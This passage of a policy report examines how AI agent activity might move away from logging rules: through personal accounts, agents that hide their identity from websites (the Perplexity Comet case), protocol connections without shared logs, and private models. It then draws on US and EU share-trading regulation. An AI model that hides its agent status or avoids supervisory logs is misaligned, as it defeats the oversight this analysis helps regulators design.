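An employee can use a personal account with an AI provider for work from a phone. Many people already have one, often free, and using it takes no new equipment or technical skill. The main risk is being disciplined if the employer finds out.

The best surveys of employees' unauthorized AI use come from outside the security industry, whose firms sell products to stop it. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the consultancy KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees asked about their own AI use admitted to breaking their employer's policies, including by uploading company information to public tools.

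That figure comes from answers people gave around the start of 2025, when most of them would have been using chatbots rather than agents. It also counts misuse of tools that the employer had approved, so the share using unapproved tools could be lower. But it shows that the habit was common before any agent logging rule existed. If a government required employers to log agents and then found widespread use of personal accounts, much of that use would have predated the requirement.

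Agents are somewhat harder for employees to use unnoticed than chatbots. An employee can paste a paragraph into a chatbot from any device, but an agent that answers work email or updates the firm's bookings needs access to those systems. An employer can refuse that access, and a well-run email system records which outside applications an employee has connected. Neither check applies to an agent that only needs the open web, like the one booking the Lisbon trip.

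How much the supervisor can still see depends on who has to keep the log. If the employer must keep it, employees can avoid it by using a personal account, because the employer may not know the account exists. If the provider must keep it, there is still a log, but it is attached to the employee's own account. The provider may not be able to tell that the work was for the travel firm, so a supervisor investigating the firm would need the employees' names first. Payment records could help if staff charge subscriptions or bookings to the company card.

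### Agents that present themselves as human users

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. A browser normally sends each website a short label, called a user-agent string, that describes the software. According to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it.

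Perplexity had good reason to expect a block. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that in August 2025 Amazon changed its robots.txt file, which lists where automated visitors may go, to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Amazon was also developing its own shopping agents. If agents must identify themselves and websites can block every agent that does, developers have a strong reason not to comply. Senator Warner's bill tries to address this by giving registered agents a right of access.

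Amazon argues that agents should disclose that they are agents. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) reports that Perplexity had stopped sending agents to shop on Amazon once before, at Amazon's request, about a year earlier, and started again when it released Comet. Amazon sued in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that the complaint accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily barred Comet from the site.

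On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted that ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Comet sends screenshots from the user's machine to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step, and the user's machine then communicates with Amazon. The court held that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. It reached the same conclusion under a similar California law.

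The court therefore never decided whether a shopping agent has to identify itself. It ruled on a temporary ban, using the evidence available so far, and said the result might differ for a more autonomous agent or one whose provider contacts the website directly. It also left room for claims under other laws. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity may still lose on other grounds.

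On 10 September, the appeals court rejected Amazon's renewed attempt to have the assistant barred, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That left the August ruling in place. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the original case. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. The August ruling depended heavily on how Comet works, so new evidence about that could still change the outcome.

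For now, some of the legal risk has moved to users. According to a footnote in the ruling, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for customers. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue users. He worries that people could face serious legal exposure just for failing to check whether each website permits their agent. A customer is probably more likely to be blocked than sued, but the travel firm would have to consider both.

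The ruling could also affect how developers build agents. Cooley advises them that agents carry more legal risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. A developer who follows that advice will send the agent's traffic through the customer's machine, where it looks to the website much like the customer's own browsing. The law against hacking would then unintentionally encourage a design that is harder for websites to recognise.

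Websites can still recognise some agents. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, and users who sent it shopping began to see a message about an unauthorised AI agent. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, so Amazon had evidently found another way to detect it. eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's argument that it must filter out AI-generated ad views before it charges advertisers, which also implies that it can, to some extent, distinguish them from human views. A small hotel is unlikely to have the same resources for detecting agents.

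Nobody outside the large websites can say how common these agents are. Canopy Management, an agency for Amazon sellers, says orders from outside agents are still too few for most brands to see in their data. But a brand would have trouble seeing them even if there were many, because an order from an unidentified agent looks like any other order.

This channel hides the agent from the website much better than from the provider. Perplexity's servers receive the screenshots and choose the next step, so Perplexity can record almost everything the assistant does. A logging duty on providers would therefore cover Comet even if it never identified itself to any shop. The supervisor loses that record only if the user also runs the model privately. In that case, the website still has a record of an order that looks human, and the payment firm has a record of a card transaction.

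### Direct connections and what the protocols record

An agent can bypass a company's website if the company offers it a direct connection. The two best-known ways to connect are open protocols, which are published rules for exchanging messages. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 to let agents built by different companies give each other work.

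With MCP, the Lisbon agent would request the airline server's list of tools, which might include one for booking flights. It would then send a request naming that tool, with the dates and the passenger's details, and the server would return a confirmation or an error. Each request carries an identifier so that the software can match it to the reply. The agent's software can state its name and version, but these could be false.

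MCP defines these messages but doesn't require anyone to keep them. Its specification only recommends that software calling tools log their use for audit purposes. MCP's logging feature lets a server send status and error messages to the software connected to it, but it doesn't create an archive or send anything to a supervisor. Some tools run on the same computer as the agent, so their messages may never cross a network.

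A2A adds more structure. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes its skills, its address and how to log in. This card covers less than the one Chan and colleagues proposed, because it needn't name the user or the user's permissions. When the employee's agent asks a travel agent to arrange the trip, the exchange becomes a task with an identifier and a status such as working, completed or failed. Either side can save that history, but A2A is designed so that neither agent has to reveal its internal reasoning or the tools it used.

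The record can break when work passes from agent to agent. Suppose the travel agent asks a third agent to find the hotel. That creates a second task with a new identifier, and A2A doesn't require anyone to pass on the first one. The employer might have a record of the first task and the hotel a record of the second, with nothing to connect them. The US share-trading audit trail prevents such breaks by linking order identifiers. Agent developers could add similar links with existing tracing tools, but both companies would have to agree to use them.

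These protocols are in one respect easier to supervise than browsing, because a message such as "book this flight on this date" is much easier to store and search than a series of screenshots and clicks. If a rule required the company at either end to keep such messages, the supervisor could get cleaner records than an ordinary website provides. If a hosted model chooses the tools, its provider will also usually receive the text of each request and whatever result the agent's software passes back. The supervisor has little to examine only when private parties run the model and both ends of the connection.

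The number of connections is growing for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025. That count excludes private servers and doesn't measure how much anyone uses the public ones. The effort of switching also varies. Connecting an agent to a tool that already supports MCP may take minutes, but if an airline offers no such connection, the travel firm would have to persuade it to build one or go back to the website.

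### Comparing the five channels

The table ranks the channels for a firm like this one, which does routine work and has no criminal purpose. The order is a judgement based on the costs and records above, and a firm with its own servers or a foreign parent company would rank some channels differently. In general, the less a channel costs to start using, the more records it leaves. A personal account costs almost nothing, but the provider still keeps a log. Running a leading model privately avoids that log but costs the most.

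Combining channels can weaken this pattern. A small open-weight model that runs on an office computer and shops through an ordinary browser is fairly cheap, and it leaves records only with the websites and payment firms. It is less capable, but it may be good enough for routine shopping. A drafter should therefore look especially closely at routine tasks that small models can already do.

| Channel | Switching cost (1 = lowest) | Remaining visibility (1 = least) | Present size | Records that still exist |
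|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts and unapproved tools | 1: no new equipment, some risk of discipline | 5: provider's log survives, but the employer may have nothing | Breaking AI policies at work was already common in early 2025; agent use unknown | Provider account, connected work systems, card payments |
| Agents that present themselves as human users | 2: easy to install, but websites may block them or enforce their terms | 4: provider can record each step, while the website may see an ordinary customer | Unknown; orders on Amazon appear to be few | Provider's log, website account, payment |
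| Hosted providers in other jurisdictions | 3: little technical work, but possible data protection problems | 3: detailed logs may exist beyond the supervisor's reach | Growing, with no reliable count for agents | Foreign provider's log, payments to the provider, websites visited |
| Direct connections without a shared log | 4: quick if both sides support them, otherwise impractical | 2: records may be scattered or never stored | More than 10,000 public MCP servers in December 2025; traffic unknown | Messages kept at either end, hosted model's log, payment |
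| Open-weight models on one's own machines | 5: expensive hardware for leading models, much less for small ones | 1: no provider's log, and the user controls the rest | Unknown; most usage figures count hosted models | Cloud rental if any, websites visited, payments |

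## Separating displacement from trend in US share trading since 2005

If agent activity in less visible channels grows in the few years after a logging rule takes effect, supervisors will have to work out how much of the growth the rule caused. US regulators have faced the same problem in share trading for two decades. In 2005 the SEC adopted a rule to reward traders for displaying their orders. Since then a growing proportion of trading has taken place where orders aren't displayed, and people still disagree about whether the rule slowed that shift, sped it up or made little difference.

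### What Rule 611 requires

Rule 611 is part of Regulation NMS, a set of SEC rules on how US share-trading venues deal with one another. It restricts trade-throughs, which are trades at a price worse than the best one displayed on another exchange. For example, if an exchange displays an offer to sell 200 shares at $40.00, a dealer can't sell 100 shares to a customer at $40.02 while that offer is available. Formally, the SEC requires each venue and dealer to keep procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent such trades.

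The SEC hoped this protection would encourage people to display orders. The seller at $40.00 reveals some information by displaying the offer, and has more reason to display the next one if brokers can't ignore it and fill buyers' orders at a higher price.

But Rule 611 doesn't force anyone to display an order or to trade with a displayed one. The dealer may sell to the customer at $40.00 or $39.99 from its own holdings without having shown an offer, while the seller on the exchange is left waiting. The rule therefore limited the prices of trades made off the exchanges but never stopped trading from moving there.

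The protection also has gaps. It covers only the best price on each exchange, only between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m., and only orders of at least a "round lot", the standard trading unit (100 shares for most stocks). One exception lets a large trader buy at worse prices if it simultaneously sends orders to take every better protected offer. These gaps let researchers compare trading under the rule with some trading outside it.

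### How much trading left the displayed markets

The SEC's long-run figures give the share of volume that traded away from venues that display orders:

| Shares listed on | February 2005 | February 2014 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | 29.4% | 38.6% | 51.9% |
| New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) | 13.0% | 34.6% | 47% |

The last column comes from a slightly different series. The SEC describes the 2005 and 2014 figures as volume at brokers and alternative trading systems that don't display orders, and the 2026 figures as all off-exchange volume. The difference is probably small now, since no alternative trading system displays its offers in the public data feed.

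These numbers include dark pools, wholesalers, single-dealer platforms and other brokers that match orders internally, so none of them is the market share of dark pools alone. They combine very different trades, such as a pension fund hiding a large order in a dark pool and somebody buying three shares on a phone.

The totals leave out hidden orders on exchanges. The hidden share of trading at the median exchange rose from 16.0% in early 2015 to 30.7% in mid-2025, and at the exchange with the most hidden trading it rose from 28.4% to 54.6%. Some of the move away from displayed orders therefore happened without traders changing venue.

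The proportion of trading that happens off exchange also depends on the unit, so a campaigner could choose between two correct figures. In January 2026, off-exchange trading made up 49.9% of all shares traded but only 44.5% of their dollar value, because the average share traded off exchange had a lower price than the average share traded on exchange.

### The case for repeal

On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 611 of Regulation NMS. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, had voted against the regulation as a commissioner in 2005. The SEC's *Regulation NMS Reforms* (2026), a fact sheet on the proposal, says the rule has led to higher costs, complexity and fragmented trading, and that today's markets are competitive and connected enough to do without it.

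The SEC's argument about exchanges is more persuasive. Any new exchange, however small, can display a protected price, so brokers have to be able to reach it or pay somebody else to. A Bank of America representative said connecting to a new exchange costs about $1.5 million, plus $200,000 a year. The rule therefore almost guarantees a new exchange some customers. Eight exchanges traded these shares in 2005, and 17 do now. The 2005 count excludes Nasdaq, which became an exchange a year later.

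Dark pools provide a rough check on this, because brokers have no similar obligation towards them. The brokers that handle most of the volume on dark pools and other alternative trading systems connect to only about half of those systems, while most exchange volume comes from brokers connected to all or nearly all exchanges. The SEC concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since some of these systems turn brokers away. The difference is still consistent with the claim that the rule makes brokers connect to exchanges they would otherwise ignore.

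That claim is about trading spreading among exchanges, not leaving them, and even that spread has not been steady. The SEC measures it with an index that is 0 when one displayed market has all the trading and approaches 1 as trading spreads out. For NYSE-listed shares, the index rose from 0.176 in 2005 to 0.816 in 2014, then fell to 0.750 by 2026, although several new exchanges had opened in the meantime. Very small exchanges barely affect the index, so it is a poor measure of how many of them brokers must connect to.

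Rule 611's link to off-exchange trading is less direct. A fund buying 500,000 shares normally has its broker split the order into many small ones. Under the rule, the broker may have to take small displayed offers on several exchanges before reaching a larger one at a worse price. Fast traders can notice the pattern and raise their prices before the fund has finished, which gives the fund a reason to trade where its orders aren't displayed. Nasdaq and other commenters say the rule also indirectly encouraged hidden trading by leaving exchanges to compete mainly on speed and fees.

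Yet the SEC warns in its own economic analysis that repeal could also push trading off the exchanges. Brokers could then trade privately at worse prices without first filling the orders displayed at better ones. The SEC can't say how much trading would move, because that depends on how many traders would like to do this, which nobody can observe while the rule is in force. It expects the effect to be limited, partly because most individual investors' orders are already filled off exchange.

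Both accounts could be true, since the rule could be driving large funds away from displayed markets while keeping other traders there. So the SEC hasn't established even whether the rule increases or decreases off-exchange trading overall.

### What the rule's defenders say

Haoxiang Zhu, a finance professor at MIT who used to run the SEC's trading and markets division, wrote to the SEC in December 2025, before the formal proposal. He doubted that competition alone would get investors good prices and called the rule the "least disruptive" way to maintain their confidence. He advised the SEC to wait for new data on how well each broker fills customers' orders, then consider changing the rule and the guidance on brokers' duties together. The SEC replies that brokers already have a legal duty to seek the best terms reasonably available, and that competition among wholesalers usually gives individual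 investors better prices than those displayed.

The SEC accepts that some of those investors could lose money to wholesalers, which might start filling some larger orders at prices worse than the displayed ones. *Letter Type B*, a form letter that individual investors sent to the SEC, quotes this admission. Citadel Securities, one of the largest wholesalers, also wants to keep the rule, even though it could be among the firms that gain from scrapping it. It argues that the SEC hasn't shown that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*.

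The exchange MEMX (2026) has a narrower objection, that repeal without matching changes to other SEC rules would reduce the number of displayed orders. MEMX has a commercial interest in the matter, but the SEC's analysis describes how this could happen. If more trades bypass displayed offers, people have less reason to display them.

Zhu's advice on timing is the most useful part of this debate for someone drafting a rule, because following it would also leave a record of trading under the old rule.

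### Other reasons trading left the exchanges

Supporters of repeal also cite the record since 2005. The American Securities Association's *ASA Submits Comments on SEC Proposal to Rescind Rule 611* says "twenty years of evidence" confirms the warnings in Atkins's original dissent. But at least three other developments in those twenty years could also have moved trading off the exchanges.

One is the sale of individual investors' orders. Wholesalers often pay retail brokers for these orders because individual investors seldom know anything about a share that the wholesaler doesn't, so trading with them is fairly safe. A wholesaler can therefore beat the displayed price slightly and still make money. The SEC cites research by Battalio and Jennings, who found that wholesalers filled 87% of retail orders entirely from their own holdings, and that 84% of those trades got a better price than the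 displayed price.

Growth in trading by individuals can raise the off-exchange share even if no trader changes habits. Suppose individuals account for 20% of all trading and do 90% of it off exchange, while everybody else does 30% off exchange. The overall off-exchange share is 42%. If individuals grow to 30% of trading and nothing else changes, it rises to 48%. Someone looking only at the total might mistakenly attribute the rise of six percentage points to a rule.

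Minimum price steps are another possible cause. For shares worth $1 or more, exchanges can't normally display prices in fractions of a cent. If many people already want to buy at $40.00 and others offer to sell at $40.01, a new buyer can't get ahead of the queue by displaying a bid of $40.005. The buyer may be able to trade at a price in between off exchange. Kwan, Masulis and McInish (2015), in *Trading rules, competition for order flow and market fragmentation*, studied shares priced around $1, below which the minimum step is much smaller. They found that dark venues took more of the trading where the one-cent step kept bids and offers artificially far apart.

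The SEC adopted its rule on price steps in the same 2005 package as Rule 611, so researchers can't separate the two rules' effects by when trading changed.

Institutions also had good reasons to hide large orders regardless of Rule 611. Fast computer trading made such orders easier to detect, and dark pools let funds avoid some of the traders most likely to exploit them. Rule 611 may have made this problem worse, as the SEC argues, but a fund would still want to conceal a 500,000-share order without it. To separate the rule's effect from this existing motive, we would need to know how much the fund would have hidden under a different rule.

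### What a comparison group adds

A researcher who only compares trading before and after a rule attributes all these developments to the rule. A comparison group consists of shares that trade under the same market conditions but are not subject to the rule. If off-exchange trading rises by ten points in the shares under the rule and by eight in the others, the rule's estimated effect is two points. This estimate assumes that off-exchange trading would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule.

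Rule 611 covered all exchange-listed stocks, so researchers had no exempt group for comparison. The nearest substitute is to compare stocks by listing exchange. Before 2005, NYSE-listed stocks already had a looser form of price protection and Nasdaq-listed stocks had none, so the new rule seems a bigger change for Nasdaq. Yet between 2005 and 2014, the share of trading away from displayed markets rose by 21.6 percentage points for NYSE-listed stocks and only 9.2 for Nasdaq-listed stocks.

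That is only weak evidence against the simple explanation that Rule 611 drove trading away. NYSE-listed shares started from a much lower level, and the two groups went through different upheavals. The NYSE was replacing floor trading with electronic trading, partly because Rule 611 protected only prices that a computer could trade against immediately.

A change in November 2025 produced a better test. The SEC reduced the round lot from 100 shares to 40 for stocks priced between about $250 and $1,000. A displayed order for 40 of these shares had no protection in October and gained it in November. Cheaper stocks kept the 100-share lot and could serve as a comparison group. The SEC looked at trades made while small displayed orders offered better prices than the 100-share ones, and counted how many skipped the better price. For off-exchange trades of 40 shares, the results were:

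| Stocks | October 2025 | November and December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Round lot cut to 40 shares | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| Round lot stayed at 100 shares | 11.4% | 11.2% |

The rate fell by 12.4 points in the first group and by 0.2 in the second, which leaves about 12.2 points attributable to the change in the round lot. The comparison group barely changes the estimate, but it makes a market-wide explanation, such as a calmer autumn, much less likely.

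The test can't show that protection alone caused the fall. The smaller round lot also changed the official best price, which many off-exchange venues use to set their own prices, and put smaller orders on the public data feed. These changes all affected the same stocks on the same day, and the SEC says it can't separate their effects. The test also measures the prices of trades rather than where they happen. Dark pool trades may stop skipping better prices but still take place in the dark pool, so the 12 points are not an estimate of displacement.

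The SEC also compared regular hours with early and late trading, when Rule 611 doesn't apply. Trades skipped better prices 0.3% of the time in regular hours, 0.5% before the market opened and 0.4% after it closed. These small differences may understate the rule's effect. A Citadel representative told the SEC that the firm behaves as if the rule applied in early and late trading too, so the comparison group was partly following it. A comparison between countries would have the same problem if a provider built logging for European customers and left it on elsewhere.

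Some comparison groups are too different to help. AFREF's *Comment on SEC Repeal of Rule 611 and 610(e)* (2026), from an advocacy group that opposes repeal, points out that crypto trading has no trade-through rule and that its brokers and dealers make far more profit per dollar traded than those in stocks. But crypto also differs from the stock market in its assets, customers and regulation, so the missing rule could explain a large part of the gap or almost none. Europe's 2018 cap on dark trading allows a much closer comparison because it applied to some shares and not others.

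### Where the proposal stands

The comment period closed on 17 August 2026. By early December the SEC had announced no final decision, so Rule 611 remains in force. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reported in October that a senior SEC official expected repeal in the first quarter of 2027.

The SEC considered alternatives such as protecting only the prices of larger exchanges and exempting large trades, but not a trial repeal in a sample of shares. If the rule ends for every share at once, researchers will again have no unaffected group to compare against, and any later rise in off-exchange trading will be open to the same dispute. Their records may also change. In November the SEC proposed rescinding the rule that created the audit trail, to change the system's governance and funding, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes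 Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

A planned change to minimum price steps could be more informative. The SEC has decided to allow half-cent steps for some stocks whose bids and offers are consistently close together, while others keep the one-cent step. The change was due in November 2026, though the SEC had received a request to postpone it. If minimum price steps push trading off the exchanges, the proportion of trading done off-exchange should fall for the half-cent stocks relative to the others. A cut in exchange fees was due at the same time, but it applies to all stocks, so comparing the two groups would remove much of its effect.

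## Tracing where trading went after Europe capped dark pools

In March 2018 European regulators suspended most dark pool trading in several hundred shares. The unaffected shares gave researchers a comparison group, which they lack for Rule 611 in the US. They could estimate how much of the suspended trading moved to lit markets, as the regulators intended, and how much moved to other venues that disclose little information before a trade.

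### What the caps restricted

European venues need a waiver to hide orders before a trade, and the caps applied to two of these waivers. The more important one lets a dark pool copy its price from another market, usually the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer on an exchange. If the best bid is €40.00 and the best offer is €40.02, a buyer and a seller in the dark pool trade at €40.01. Each gets a price one cent better than they would by accepting the one displayed on the exchange, without revealing an order. The other waiver covers trades that two parties negotiate privately and then complete on a venue.

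Canada and Australia had set conditions on the price of dark trades, but Europe capped their volume. Each share had two caps, both measured over the previous 12 months. If trading under the waivers on one venue exceeded 4% of the share's total volume on EU venues, that venue had to stop using the waivers for that share for six months. If the figure for all venues together exceeded 8%, every venue had to stop for six months. Large orders were exempt, with a minimum size of €15,000 to €650,000 depending on how heavily the share traded.

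The caps were due to start in January 2018 alongside many other changes to European trading rules, but venues had sent incomplete data, so the first suspensions came on 12 March. The delay let researchers separate the effect of the caps from whatever changed for all shares in January. Guagliano and colleagues report that suspensions had affected more than 1,300 shares and similar instruments by early September.

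Traders and venues don't seem to have gamed the 8% cap by holding back dark trading in stocks that were close to it. If they had, an unusual number of stocks would have ended up just under 8%. Johann, Putnins and colleagues (2019) looked for such a cluster in *Quasi-Dark Trading* and found none. No single firm controls a year of trading in a stock across every venue, but a dark pool could more easily have kept its own volume under the 4% cap for a single venue.

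### Comparing suspended shares with similar ones

Johann and colleagues compared 614 shares under the 8% suspension with 468 others. For each share, they calculated how trading was split among types of venue before and after 12 March, up to 11 May.

The suspended and unsuspended shares already differed before the caps. British shares were more likely to be suspended and German ones less likely, and the suspended companies were smaller on average. If trading in British companies changed that spring for some other reason, the change would look like an effect of the ban in a simple comparison of the two groups. The researchers therefore estimated each share's probability of suspension from its size, country, index membership, recent dark trading and minimum price step, then gave more weight to unsuspended shares that resembled the suspended ones. They dropped shares whose suspension was almost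 certain or almost impossible, because these had no good counterpart in the other group.

The table shows average market shares before and after the ban, and the weighted estimate of the ban's effect in percentage points. "Block venues" are dark venues that trade the large orders exempt from the ban.

| Where trading took place | Suspended shares | Other shares | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
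| Dark pools, ordinary orders | 5.25% → 0% | 2.80% → 2.67% | No separate estimate |
| Block venues | 2.37% → 2.86% | 0.87% → 0.87% | +0.65 |
| Periodic auctions | 0.66% → 2.43% | 0.37% → 0.61% | +1.26 |
| Internalising dealers | 18.85% → 21.30% | 14.48% → 16.77% | +0.80 |
| Lit markets | 46.45% → 43.91% | 57.91% → 53.69% | +1.18 |
| Scheduled auctions, such as the opening and close | 6.35% → 7.80% | 4.73% → 5.42% | +0.06, not significant |
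| Other private trades, mostly with dealers | 20.06% → 21.65% | 18.84% → 19.97% | −0.04, not significant |

The lit markets' row suggests that the ban slowed a decline that was happening anyway. Their share of trading fell by 2.5 points in the suspended companies after the ban, compared with 4.2 points in the other companies. Without that comparison group, someone might conclude that the ban had backfired.

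In one of two checks, the researchers focused on shares near the 8% limit, since those just above and just below it should be much alike except for the suspension. Periodic auctions and block venues again gained significantly. The estimated gain for lit markets was about as large as before but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and most of the dealers' gain disappeared.

The other check used 24 shares that should have come under suspension in March but, because of faulty data, did not until April. If something else about heavily dark-traded shares had caused the shift, these 24 should have shown it in March too. Their trading did not shift significantly until April, when periodic auctions and dealers gained. That makes it much more likely that the ban itself caused the shift.

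The dealers' gain is the least certain in the table, because it depends on the method and because the data sources disagree about how much dealers traded. In Johann and colleagues' commercial data, these dealers accounted for 14% to 19% of trading in early 2018. In ESMA's own data, which Guagliano and colleagues used, they accounted for less than 4% of the whole market in January. The samples differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap, so the two sources must classify dealers' trades differently.

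### How much of the trading stayed out of the lit markets

Johann and colleagues' summary rounds the gains to about 1.0 point for lit markets, 0.6 for block venues, 1.3 for periodic auctions and 0.8 for internalising dealers. These add up to 3.7 points, of which 2.7 went to venues less transparent than the lit markets. The displacement share is therefore:

(0.6 + 1.3 + 0.8) ÷ 3.7 = 73%

The unrounded estimates in the table give 70%, mainly because they put the lit markets' gain nearer 1.2 points.

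Using the gains as the total is reasonable because market shares add up to 100%, so whatever the dark pools lost, other venues gained. The researchers also found no significant change in the total value of trading, so there is little sign that much of it stopped. The dark pools' raw loss of 5.25 points is larger than 3.7, probably because the weighted comparison drops the stocks most certain to be suspended, which tended to have the most dark trading.

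Counting the block venues as less transparent is a matter of judgement, because funds may have been using the large-order exemption as written, or traders may have bundled small orders to qualify for it. If the block venues don't count, the displacement share falls to 2.1 out of 3.7, or 57%.

There is some evidence of bundling. Ibikunle, Li and colleagues found in *Dark matters* that the average dark trade in suspended British shares became much larger after the ban, which they attribute to traders using the exemption. But the ban removed the small trades, so the average would have risen even if nobody had changed the size of an order. The block venues' gain of 0.65 points is more convincing, because removing small trades from the dark pools would not by itself increase large trades' share of the whole market.

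*Banning Dark Pools* (Neumeier, Gozluklu and colleagues, 2021), a paper published by the FCA, provides data for a second estimate. It compared 257 suspended British shares with 72 others for about four weeks on either side of the ban. In the suspended shares, dark pools lost 5.4 points relative to the others, while lit markets gained 1.3 points and scheduled auctions 1.1. The remaining 3.0 points went to less transparent venues, which implies a displacement share of 56%. Among those venues, however, only periodic auctions had a statistically significant gain, of 1.2 points.

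| Estimate | Points moved | Displacement share | Without block venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johann and colleagues, rounded | 3.7 | 73% | 57% |
| Johann and colleagues, unrounded | 3.9 | 70% | 53% |
| Neumeier and colleagues, British shares | 5.4 | 56% | 50% |

This calculation treats scheduled auctions as transparent. Johann and colleagues class them as partly dark because the auctions publish only a provisional price and volume while orders accumulate. Their classification hardly affects their own result, but it would raise the British figure from 56% to 76%. A drafter borrowing one of these percentages therefore needs to know which venues it counts.

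The percentages are also imprecise. The 95% range for the lit markets' gain in Johann and colleagues' main estimate runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.1 points. If the total that moved is held fixed, the displacement share could be anywhere from about 45% to 95%. The evidence supports saying that about half or more of the trading went to less transparent venues, but not that the 73% share would hold under another rule.

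The 73% displacement share covers trading that moved to venues less transparent than the lit markets regulators wanted it to use. Most of those venues publish at least slightly more information than the dark pools did, so the figure doesn't mean that the market became darker. A periodic auction publishes a provisional price and volume for the fraction of a second it lasts, and internalising dealers must publish prices for small trades.

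Supervisors could also still see the trading. Neumeier and colleagues used FCA records that identify the trader on every type of venue, so the European figure measures only how far the rule failed to bring activity into public view.

### What happened when the suspensions ended

Guagliano and colleagues followed 608 shares whose suspensions ran from March to September 2018. Dark pools' share of trading fell from over 7% in January to under 1% in August, while periodic auctions' share rose from under 1% to 4%. When the suspensions ended, dark pools' share recovered to over 5% and periodic auctions' share fell to 2.5%. These figures exclude dealers' trades and large exempt orders from the total, so they aren't directly comparable with Johann and colleagues' market shares.

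The reversal is good evidence that the ban caused the shift. An unrelated trend might have increased trading in periodic auctions in March, but it is unlikely to have reversed just as the suspensions ended.

Trading didn't return completely, though. Neumeier and colleagues found that, in British shares that went through both the ban and its end, periodic auctions handled 0.5% of trading before the ban and 1.5% after it ended. In shares that were never banned, the auctions also grew, from 0.2% to 0.9%. They may have been growing anyway, or the ban may have led brokers to connect to them and then use them for other shares too. If the ban did have that effect, it also influenced the comparison group, and the studies understate its impact.

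The rule had been public since 2014, which gave firms nearly four years to build alternatives. Johann and colleagues describe new periodic auctions and block venues that opened in anticipation of the caps, and Neumeier and colleagues report that several trading firms set up internalising businesses for the same reason.

Johann and colleagues think traders also began to leave the dark pools early, because the pools' share of trading just before the ban was below its average for the previous 12 months. That comparison is unreliable because the 12-month average is a percentage of trading on venues only, while the later figure is a percentage of all trading, including dealers' trades. The larger total would make the pools' share look smaller even if no traders had left.

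### How a 10% rise can fit with a one-point gain

Guagliano and colleagues also estimated that turnover on lit markets, including scheduled auctions, rose by about 10% in the suspended shares. This looks much larger than a gain of one percentage point in market share, partly because the units differ. If €100 million of a suspended share trades each day, €46 million of it on lit markets, a one-point gain in market share raises lit trading to €47 million, an increase of about 2%.

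That leaves most of the 10% unexplained. If lit turnover rises by 10%, to €50.6 million, but the lit markets' portion of trading rises only from 46% to 47%, total trading in the share must reach about €108 million. Both findings can therefore hold if total trading in suspended shares grew by about 8% relative to other shares. The 10% is also relative to unsuspended shares, whose lit turnover fell that year.

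It isn't clear that total trading grew in this way. Johann and colleagues found no significant change, but their data stop in May, while the ESMA study runs to September and covers a smaller set of 473 shares. When Guagliano and colleagues looked only at the 20 trading days before and after each suspension, they too found no significant effect on lit turnover. When they matched the shares in two other ways, the rise was around 20%. They describe their results as "directional rather than precise effects". Supporters of the caps who quote only the 10% figure are relying on an estimate that depends heavily on the method.

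### Closing one dark pool at a time

Under the 4% cap, trading in a share was suspended in one dark pool but could continue in the others. *Competing for dark trades* (Irvine and Karmaziene, 2025) examined 141 of these suspensions between 2018 and 2022 and found that very little of the trading moved to other dark pools.

By their estimate, total dark trading in a share fell by more than half over its six-month suspension. This understates the drop because ESMA's data give totals for the previous 12 months, which would have fallen by only about half after six months even if dark trading had stopped. Ordinary dark trading in these shares must have nearly stopped, although every share had at least one other pool available.

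A dark pool can match a trade only if a buyer and a seller both use it. When the main pool closes, traders may split up among other pools and find no match. In half of the cases, a single venue had handled all the dark trading in the share before its suspension, so traders had no obvious pool to move to. The data include only completed trades, so an order that moved to another pool and went unfilled looks the same as an order that nobody sent.

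The exception supports this explanation. Where only two pools had been active, traders knew where others would go, and 7% of the lost trading moved to the second pool. Where there had been more than two, the second pool gained nothing. Irvine and Karmaziene also suggest that traders didn't think it worthwhile to build a relationship with another pool just to trade one company's shares. Cost probably didn't stop them, since large brokers already had access to all the pools.

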